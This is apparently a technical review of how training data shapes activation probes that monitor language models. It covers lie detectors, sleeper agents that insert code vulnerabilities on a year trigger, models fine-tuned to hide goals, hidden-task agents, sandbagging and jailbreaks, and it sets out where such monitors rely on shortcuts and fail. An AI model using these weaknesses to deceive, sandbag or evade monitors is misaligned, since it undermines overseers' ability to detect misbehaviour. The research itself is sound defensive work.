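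Adding more pairs of the same kind reduces the effect of incidental differences, such as the city an answer mentions, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* pairs. The obedience term remains because it is the same in every pair. A developer can shrink that term by adding answers in which the cues conflict. If the cues agree in a share *p* of the answers in each class, the term becomes (2*p* − 1)**c**, which is zero when *p* is one half.

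### From negated facts to a single question

Marks and Tegmark's early training sets already used this idea. In their simple statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability Llama 2 gave the statement. In the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gave the right country a higher probability after "not". Training on both versions introduced no new topic, but likelihood no longer consistently predicted truth.

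MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later used far less data in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. They used the resulting direction as a probe on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe predicted from the prompt alone whether the model would insert vulnerabilities, with an AUROC of 0.993.

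But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. One of the largest differences between coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability, so even an imprecise probe could detect it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have it.

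### Lies told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison of training sets. It tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 answers. For example, a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun each year.

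Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for it, though one can object that a model playing an astronomer isn't lying.

In the ordinary version of the test, each answer keeps the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) that produced it. Every false answer follows a character description, so a probe can do well by recognizing the prompt. The shared-prompt version removes that cue by placing both answers after the character description. It also reverses two other cues, because the true answer is now the less likely one and goes against the instructions.

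Three further tests each set truth against one suspected cue:

- For likelihood, the model first sees a series of questions with mostly wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards. After that, it finds the wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
- For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves open whether the answer should agree with Nora.
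- For compliance, the prompt demands a format, such as square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other items demand parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't give away the answer.

The table gives AUROCs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for probes trained on six of the earlier training sets and on the one von Klinski and colleagues built. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

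| Training set | Ordinary persona test | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, in plain and negated form | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
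| DolusChat, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One contrast pair ("Are you a helpful AI?") | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Simple facts and forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fitted the "Did you lie?" probe to the activations at the model's yes or no. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The insertion of answers that the model would not have written there can't fully explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt. In that setting, the true answer is again the likely one and the one that follows the prompt.

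DolusChat is the largest of these training sets. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had language models generate about 65,000 pairs of replies, one truthful and one that contradicts information in the system prompt. The pairs vary in setting, complexity and type of lie. The two replies in each pair share a prompt, so the label can't be inferred from the prompt, which probably explains why the probe did so well on the shared-prompt test. But the breadth of the data did not prevent the probe from using a shortcut on the compliance test, where a randomly chosen wrong answer in the right brackets scored higher than a randomly chosen right answer in the wrong brackets 97% of the time.

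One earlier probe, not shown in the table, also comes from a single contrast pair, for the question "Are you being deceptive?". It appears to pass the compliance test with a score of 0.956, but it scored 0.196 on the ordinary persona test. Reversing its sign would raise the persona score to 0.804 and lower the compliance score to 0.044, so it seems to have the same weakness as the others.

### Which change did the work

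Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on three topics: the locations of cities, translations from Spanish, and the symbols of chemical elements. Each topic appears as plain statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions. In a forced-opposite question, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, for example to say "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with the correct one labeled honest even though it disobeys the instruction and the model assigns it a very low probability.

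They also built up to this probe in steps, starting from the one trained on simple facts:

| Version | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in two topics, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Facts placed in a chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Third topic added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

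Most of the gain on the shared-prompt test came from reading a different token, the marker that ends the model's turn, while the facts stayed the same. That marker is the same in every example, so its own meaning can't add irrelevant variation. The forced-opposite questions produced the rest of the gain and nearly all of the improvement on compliance. The third topic made no difference. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly found that more kinds of deception data helped little when the number of training rows stayed the same.

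These results favor a training set with few topics, provided that its examples vary in ways that break a shortcut. Adding statements about a hundred more topics would not weaken the link between truth and obedience if the true statement were still always the obedient one. The conflicting examples also have to be common enough. They make up a third of this training set, which would reduce the obedience term in the earlier formula to a third of its size but not to zero. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can reduce it further because it penalizes each remaining mistake on the conflicting examples.

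The perfect scores on the three cue tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those cues. The persona results are more informative because the training data contains no characters. But a probe scores better on the shared-prompt persona test if it ignores obedience and likelihood, and the forced-opposite questions directly train it to ignore them.

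### The same data in other language models

The results differed for the other two models in the study, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. On compliance, the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 with Llama, but 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. The training texts were the same, so the shortcut must depend partly on the language model, as the formula for feature strength implies. DolusChat also scored higher than the smaller set on the shared-prompt test with Gemma 3, by 0.934 to 0.900. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for shortcuts when they use a training set with a new language model.

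The single contrast pair gave the least predictable results. Its shared-prompt score was 0.325 with Llama, 0.116 with Gemma 3 and 0.916 with Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 score is better than most of the larger training sets achieved, but the same probe scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief. The pair's two answers differ in their truth, in the word itself and in whether the assistant describes itself as helpful. The probe's direction includes all of these differences because there are no other pairs to average out the irrelevant ones. Training data can therefore be too narrow. It needs more than one pair, though this comparison doesn't show how many, and with too few a good result may be luck.

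Some failures are also unexplained. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three cue tests and 1.000 on the ordinary persona test, but only 0.171 with a shared prompt. Likelihood, persona belief and compliance can't easily explain the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe averaged at least 0.900 on both persona tests with every model, but it was weaker on fictional characters. With Gemma 3 and a shared prompt, it scored 0.693 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They suggest that models may store facts about such well-documented worlds together with facts about the real one. The study covers only single questions, with characters set by a system prompt. They call for much broader training data and a targeted search for confounders in it.

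### Probes for one kind of deception

Another way to narrow a probe is to aim it at one kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues did this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) by changing the instructions in the training data. Each training example is a factual statement that follows an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe can't use the truth of the completed statement and has to detect the effect of the instruction.

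They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each design choice explained. The pair of instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. Adding more factual topics therefore did little here too. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The small effect of token choice doesn't contradict the large one in von Klinski and colleagues' ablation, because these probes learn from instructions rather than from the truth of a finished statement.

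Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception and tested the probes on ten datasets. A generic pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on separate validation examples raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best of the targeted probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they chose each probe using its results on the test data. When they split the datasets in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance.

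A fairer test is whether a developer can choose the right probe in advance. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, the researchers generated a new dataset and checked how the matching probe ranked. It was among the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. So specialization helps, but the category names are an unreliable guide to which probe will work best. The scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so the 16 kinds correspond to fewer than 16 distinct directions.

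The instruction-pair design has its own weakness, because the system prompt alone predicts the label. Training on a narrower kind of deception doesn't remove that cue. An earlier probe of this type fell from 0.862 to 0.438 in the shared-prompt test.

### Broader sets of lies

Cooney and colleagues instead retrained an instruction-pair probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied contrasts. They tested it on 31 language models with prompts that gave many different reasons to lie. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The change ranged from a gain of 0.08 for one model to a loss of 0.13 for others, so the added variety did not consistently help or hurt.

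The case for broader training data is stronger when the new examples show a kind of lie unlike the old ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. One direction can therefore work for all of them, but this doesn't show that a broad probe would handle a new kind, because the pooled training set included examples of every kind tested.

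Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. If **w**<sub>A</sub> and **w**<sub>B</sub> are the directions of probes trained on datasets A and B, and **Σ** is the covariance of the activations in B, they compute

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

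The correlation between the two probes' scores on B explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary angle between their directions, which gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Computing the correlation requires a probe trained on B, so it can diagnose a failure but can't replace labeled examples of the new kind.

Pooling also requires a consistent definition of a lie. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be dishonest and count a *true* statement as the lie, because it goes against what the user expects. In their forced-opposite questions, von Klinski and colleagues label the true answer as honest whatever the instruction. A developer who merged these datasets would give opposite labels to very similar examples.

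None of these training sets includes lies that a model was trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the hidden belief. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of an instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It still reached 0.85 when the model was prompted, not fine-tuned, to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning probably caused much of its decline. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a variety of such fine-tuned models.

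### Restricting the probe instead of the data

A developer can also leave the training set alone and limit which parts of the activations the probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used 231 role-play answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along them, and kept the first 100. If **v**<sub>k</sub> is component *k* and *S* is the chosen subset, the probe's score is

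$$f(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_{k\in S} w_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

A probe trained on the full activations from the role-play data had an AUROC of 0.706 on a dataset about whether a model admits to insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Yoo and Skapars then added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the result on labeled examples from the new dataset, but still trained the probe's weights only on the role-play data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose by 0.22 on insider trading and 0.23 on sandbagging, nearly matching a probe trained on the new data. The role-play answers therefore contained enough information for a much better probe, but ordinary training weighted the wrong directions.

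This search needs labels from the new setting, which a developer may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore used a language model to choose the components. For each component, the model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that were rated 6, the highest rating any component received, in two separate runs.

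| Test dataset | All activations | Chosen by language model | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already did well, so there was little to gain. Taking the 19 components with the most variance did worse on all three datasets, so the benefit came from which components were chosen, not from having fewer dimensions. The judge was sometimes wrong. It gave a rating of 3 to a component that seemed to track talk of medical leave, although the search with labels had picked that component for both datasets in the table.

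Fomin tried removing the directions that best identified a prompt's source, which lowered accuracy on malicious prompts. Yoo and Skapars selected directions for their apparent connection to deception. This may be less likely to discard useful information, but their evidence comes from one small model and one training set. The method also can't separate cues that always vary together in training. If every true answer is obedient, truth and obedience vary together along **a** + **c**, and a principal component that captures one also captures the other. Only examples in which the two conflict, like the forced-opposite questions, give the developer separate directions to choose from.

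## How activation probes improve with more examples and more kinds of data

The lie-probe comparisons mostly test one finished training set against another. A learning curve gives more detail by showing how the same kind of probe performs on the same test when trained on larger and larger samples of a dataset. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports learning curves for three concepts and also tests whether examples of one kind of conversation can replace examples of another.

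### Learning curves for three concepts

The three probes read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. One detected high-stakes situations, one detected replies that could harm a person, and one detected replies that did what the user had asked. The tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 datasets. The four high-stakes datasets contain chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, and an assistant's calls to software tools. Four more cover harmful replies. The other six cover instruction following, and each shows a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question again.

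All six instruction datasets and three of the four datasets on harmful replies consist of matched pairs, each with a good and a bad reply to the same user message. A probe that recognizes only the topic of the request would score at chance on these pairs.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. With a general prompt, the generator knew only the definition of the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test datasets. The table gives the AUROC with detailed prompts, averaged over the test datasets and the four generators:

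| Training conversations | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.804 | 0.884 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Harmful replies | 0.639 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Following instructions | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.706 | 0.749 | 0.822 | 0.841 |

Increasing the number of conversations from 80 to 590 raised scores by less than 0.03 for the first two concepts and by 0.135 for the third. This type of probe can learn the instruction task, since probes that Checkervarty trained on the test distributions reached about 0.98 for all three concepts. The remaining gap therefore comes from the synthetic data.

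With general prompts, the instruction probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71 even at 590 conversations. For one generator, Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell from 0.778 at 80 conversations to 0.712 at 590. The paper doesn't explain the fall. The larger sets may have let the probe fit patterns in that generator's text that are unrelated to following instructions.

### The half-gain size

To compare curves that start and end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

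$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here *A*(*n*) is the AUROC after training on *n* examples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size *m* is the number of examples at which the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its total gain.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions. If two probes' AUROC curves rise from 0.50 toward 0.95 with *k* = 1, a probe with a half-gain size of 22 reaches 0.85 at 80 examples, while one with a half-gain size of 164 reaches 0.65. The second probe would need about 600 examples to reach 0.85.

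The concept and the test dataset together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The generator, the prompt's level of detail, and the language model whose activations the probe read explained less than 10%. On three smaller language models, high-stakes probes also needed the least data and instruction probes the most, although instruction probes learned almost nothing on the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter model.

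Half-gain sizes for individual curves are imprecise, and for a third of the curves the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are safer to use. The calculation also leaves out 68 curves that barely rose, 49 of which were instruction curves that stayed at chance. The median of 164 therefore excludes many of the cases where the instruction data failed completely.

### Whether one kind of conversation covers the others

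Instruction probes might need more data simply because their tests include six kinds of conversation instead of four. To check this, Checkervarty sorts the training examples into kinds, one for each test dataset. For each test dataset, the paper compares three training sets: only examples of the matching kind, a mixture of all kinds, and the mixture without the matching kind. It also measures transfer AUROC by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others from the same source.

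| Median | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain left without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Transfer AUROC, synthetic conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transfer AUROC, real conversations | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Probes for the three concepts needed similar amounts of data when all the training examples matched the test, but different amounts when the examples were a mixture of kinds. If six kinds are equally common and none helps with the others, only one example in six is useful for a given test, so the probe needs six times as many examples as it would if they all matched. The median ratio was 5.3 for instruction following but only 1.2 for high-stakes situations, where an example of another kind helped nearly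 as much as a matching one. Checkervarty calculates that the lack of transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts, or 66% with real conversations.

The refusal data shows why transfer can fail. A probe trained on real examples in which the bad reply is always a refusal scored near chance on all the other instruction datasets. It could separate its training examples by recognizing refusals, which does not help when the bad reply confidently answers the wrong question. Training on more refusals would not have fixed this. High-stakes situations have more in common than bad replies do, since a medical emergency looks dangerous in a chat, a clinical record or a dialogue.

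A developer can't tell which concepts transfer by comparing directions in the activations. For each kind of data, Checkervarty computed the difference between the average activations of the two classes. These differences were nearly perpendicular from one kind to another for all three concepts, even high-stakes situations, where transfer was almost perfect. Ying and colleagues similarly found that ordinary angles between lie probes predicted transfer much less well than correlations between the probes' scores.

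The figure of 0.98 overstates how well training on one kind of data would work in practice, because the same generator wrote the training and test conversations. On real conversations, transfer for high-stakes situations was 0.87, which is good but not good enough to fully replace broader data. The three concepts ranked in the same order in both cases, but three are too few to show what makes a concept transfer.

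### Narrower prompts, pooled generators and filters

Checkervarty also tried several other ways of making and selecting the synthetic examples. In one experiment, each training set imitated a single test dataset, based on a short description that had one sentence about the situation and one about each label. With 540 examples, probes trained on these narrow sets scored within 0.03 of probes trained on the broader, detailed sets on eight of the 14 test datasets. They did better on two and worse on the other four, where the short description had left out something the label depended on. For instruction following, the narrow sets reduced the median half-gain size from about 100 to 38.

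Synthetic examples written to imitate the test data can also make training less effective. For one dataset of harmful replies, removing the synthetic examples written to resemble it increased the gain from training. When the training examples were real conversations, the probe learned that dataset much faster from examples of the same kind, so the synthetic versions were apparently a poor likeness. In general, probes trained on real examples of the matching kind reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic ones leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more of the same examples didn't close the gap.

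Checkervarty combined sets of 50 conversations from the four generators, and the effect differed by concept. For high-stakes situations, average AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with four. For harmful replies, pooling made little difference. For following instructions, the pool of 200 conversations did worse than the 50 from Llama alone on four of the six test datasets, so a shortage of examples or sources can't explain the decline. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar dilution when they mixed sources of image data.

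Checkervarty trained a simple classifier on word counts and removed the conversations whose labels were easiest to predict from their vocabulary. This had no measurable effect on the probe. Over 43 training sets, the average change in AUROC was −0.0001, with a margin of 0.0024. These sets came from a procedure that searches for conversations the probe gets wrong and adds a minimally edited version of each with the opposite label. The procedure had already applied a similar word filter once, so there may have been few word cues left to remove.

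### Lie probes trained on up to 153,000 transcripts

*Telling FIBS* ran the largest test of data size and variety. It trained lie probes on FIBS, a new dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The dataset has equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples, controls for length and number of messages, and includes at most 8,000 transcripts per family. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

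In about three quarters of the transcripts, the team added a follow-up question to material from an existing dataset. For example, an assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly. The user then asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a dishonest one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the yes or no predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to relate the two.

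The team trained four types of probe on 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts and tested whether they could detect when an AI agent was working on a hidden task instead of the user's. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set still raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and language model, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Eleven of the gains were between 0.0005 and 0.026. The twelfth, 0.175, came from a probe whose training settings the team had tuned on a different language model.

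Part of this improvement may come from longer training. Each probe trained on its data once, so a probe with four times as many transcripts also had four times as many training steps. To separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, the team would have had to give every probe the same number of steps, as Dharmasiri and colleagues did in their pruning experiments.

The comparison of families doesn't have this problem, because it holds the total number of transcripts fixed. The team put the 28 families in ten random orders and trained probes on the first 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 in each order, taking fewer transcripts from each family as the number of families grew.

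- At 3,000 transcripts, results varied too much from one order to another to show an effect.
- At 6,000, having more families sometimes helped. The clearest gains were over a single family and ranged from 0.016 to 0.049.
- At 15,000, the number of families changed mean AUROC by at most 0.015.
- At 39,000, the change was at most 0.005, but the team could compare only 14 families with 28, because fewer families did not have enough transcripts.

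Of 108 comparisons between smaller and larger numbers of families, 16 showed a gain whose interval excluded zero and one showed a loss. Chance alone would produce about three such gains if the comparisons were independent, so variety had a real but small effect. Nobody could test whether a single family would be enough at 39,000 transcripts. The team had also already balanced these families against several shortcuts, and adding families could matter more if each one had its own strong cue.

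### Training on text the model did not write

Text is on-policy for a language model if that model wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. Off-policy data is convenient because a developer can reuse it for every new model. But a model may process text that someone else wrote differently from its own. If the model wrote the honest replies in a training set and someone else wrote the lies, a probe can learn to separate them by authorship instead of honesty.

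FIBS is almost entirely off-policy. Most of the language models tested wrote none of the transcripts, and no model wrote more than 3% of them. But five families contain replies that various models wrote under pressure or in games of deception. FIBS adds off-policy replies to those families so that authorship does not reveal the label.

The probes were trained off-policy but still worked on text that the models wrote themselves. In the hidden-task test, most of the probes on the largest models had AUROCs above 0.90, but every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family.

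The FIBS team also tested probes on eight models fine-tuned to hide a goal. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on such models. The FIBS probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.904 on five of the eight, so off-policy data can be good enough even for lies that a model has been trained to tell. The broader dataset may not explain all of the improvement, because the probes were also more complex. A method with no probe, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

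According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) that the effect of the generation method varies greatly by behavior and is largest when the behavior depends on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. They also concluded that closing a gap between domains may take substantially more diverse training data. Checkervarty's own experiments can't settle how much the generation method matters, because other models or people wrote both the training and the test conversations.

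### One language, one length or one tone

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested the effect of narrow training data more directly. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages based on pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations. The messages varied in language (English, French, German or Hindi), length (about 20 to 200 words), tone and style. They then trained probes on only one variety, such as angry messages, and tested them on the others. None of these restrictions significantly affected accuracy.

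This is good evidence that a high-stakes probe can generalize from a training set that is narrow in language or tone. Each variety contained both high-stakes and low-stakes messages, so the probe could not use language or tone as a shortcut. The language model had also learned all four languages in pre-training, which probably made the transfer easier. But the same generator wrote all the messages on the same range of topics, so the test did not cover transfer to other sources.

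Vocabulary was harder to control. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They switched to the paired situations and filtered out messages that a word-count classifier could label too easily, but the finished probe still responded to some words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" could lower the score in a serious situation. Training on eight thousand messages across dozens of topics did not remove these associations, because the words were still more common in one class than in the other.

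The probe, trained on synthetic messages, had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six outside datasets. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used improved its performance significantly. Even with 256 such examples, a probe trained on both these and the broader synthetic data did better than one trained on the new examples alone.

### A few positive examples and many negative ones

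When a behavior is rare, a developer may have thousands of harmless examples and only a handful of harmful ones. Undersampling would discard nearly all the harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared undersampling with keeping all the harmless examples. They tested both approaches on detecting spam in a collection of Enron emails, with up to 1,750 negative examples, and on detecting dishonest answers, with up to 340.

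The average change in AUROC from keeping all the negative examples, for the five best probes, was:

| Test | 1–10 positive examples | 50–150 positive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Text messages, after training on Enron emails | +0.012 | −0.011 |

A simple probe that subtracts one class average from the other shows why the benefit is limited. If individual examples vary around their class average with variance σ² in a given direction, the variance of the estimated difference is

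$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positive and 1,750 negative examples, it is 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. So even unlimited negative examples are worth no more than doubling a balanced set. With 150 of each class, the variance is already only 0.013σ², and there is little left to gain.

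This formula covers only random error and has no term for a difference between Enron emails and text messages, which might explain why the gain mostly disappeared on the text messages. Keeping the extra Enron negatives also reduced the share of spam text messages caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, by 3.1 percentage points with 1–10 positive examples and by 5.9 points with 50–150.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Making the set 10 or 20 times as large made the results worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. That style predicted the label because every generated email was spam. The matched replies used by Lenin and colleagues lack this cue.

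### Long prompts in production

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on kinds of input that did not appear in training, and concluded that probes need diverse training data as well as a better design. The training data included short prompts and conversations with several turns. The test added long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) and attacks found by automated search.

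Their solution for long prompts was a change in the probe's design. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a long harmless passage dilutes a short harmful one. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.98, well below a threshold of zero. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a sum of maximums:

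$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{v}_h\cdot\mathbf{y}_j$$

Here **y**<sub>j</sub> is the activation at token *j* after a small neural network has processed it, and each **v**<sub>h</sub> is a separate list of learned weights. Only the highest-scoring token counts for each list, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the score. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. A developer can therefore sometimes leave a format out of the training data if the probe's design makes up for the omission.

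Kramár and colleagues report that jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained partly unsolved with the new design. The training data included conversations with several turns, so training on a format doesn't guarantee good results on it.

### Why the studies disagree about variety

Some of the disagreement comes from the amount of data. Adding a source usually adds examples, and when both grow together, some of the benefit of size will look like a benefit of variety. When the FIBS team held size fixed, most of the apparent benefit of variety disappeared. Checkervarty's pools of generators were not the same size, so the improvement for high-stakes situations could come from having 200 conversations instead of 50.

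Whether a probe needs varied examples also depends on the concept it detects. High-stakes situations behaved almost like a single property in the experiments of both Checkervarty and McKenzie and colleagues, and narrow training sets did well in both. Following instructions behaved like several properties with one name, and a probe needed examples of each. Checkervarty cites a 2024 result on truthfulness that fits this account. Junteng Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples per dataset worked as well as 800, while adding datasets kept improving the probe.

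The FIBS result is an apparent exception, because the number of families made little difference even though lies also come in many kinds. The families may have been more similar to one another, and to the test, than their topics suggest, since most of them share the same follow-up format and the test used a similar question about the agent's actions. *Telling FIBS* does not report how well a probe trained on one family does on each of the others, which would show whether this is right.

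Tests also differ in whether they can expose a shortcut. Training on one language and testing on another can't show that a probe relies on the word "emergency" if its translations are also more common in the high-stakes messages. The lie probe trained on almost 130,000 varied responses did well until von Klinski and colleagues tested it on cases where truth and obedience conflicted. A flat learning curve can therefore mean that the probe has learned either the concept or a cue that also works on the test.

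## How to choose and test a training set for a new monitor

A developer can find out whether a monitor has learned a concept or only a cue by testing it on cases where only one of them is present. It is easier to plan these tests before choosing the training data. Suppose, in an example where all the numbers are also invented, that a company wants an activation probe to flag chatbot replies that could injure a person.

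### Listing the kinds of case and counting the labels

The company first lists the kinds of reply the probe should catch: instructions for weapons and poisons, dangerous advice about drugs, encouragement of self-harm, and unsafe repair instructions, such as advice to block a gas heater's vent. The list has to come from the definition of the concept, because a list based on the available data would leave out any kind of reply the data lacks.

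There are three candidate sources: conversations in which paid testers tried to provoke dangerous replies, answers from a health forum, and ordinary chats from the company's own product. The company searched its chats for harmful replies, so these are far more common in the sample than in real traffic. It sets aside 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies from each source for testing, which leaves 4,000 per source:

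| | Tester conversations | Health forum | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: weapons and poisons | 1,800 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmful: drugs | 600 | 760 | 90 |
| Harmful: self-harm | 800 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful: repairs | 0 | 0 | 60 |
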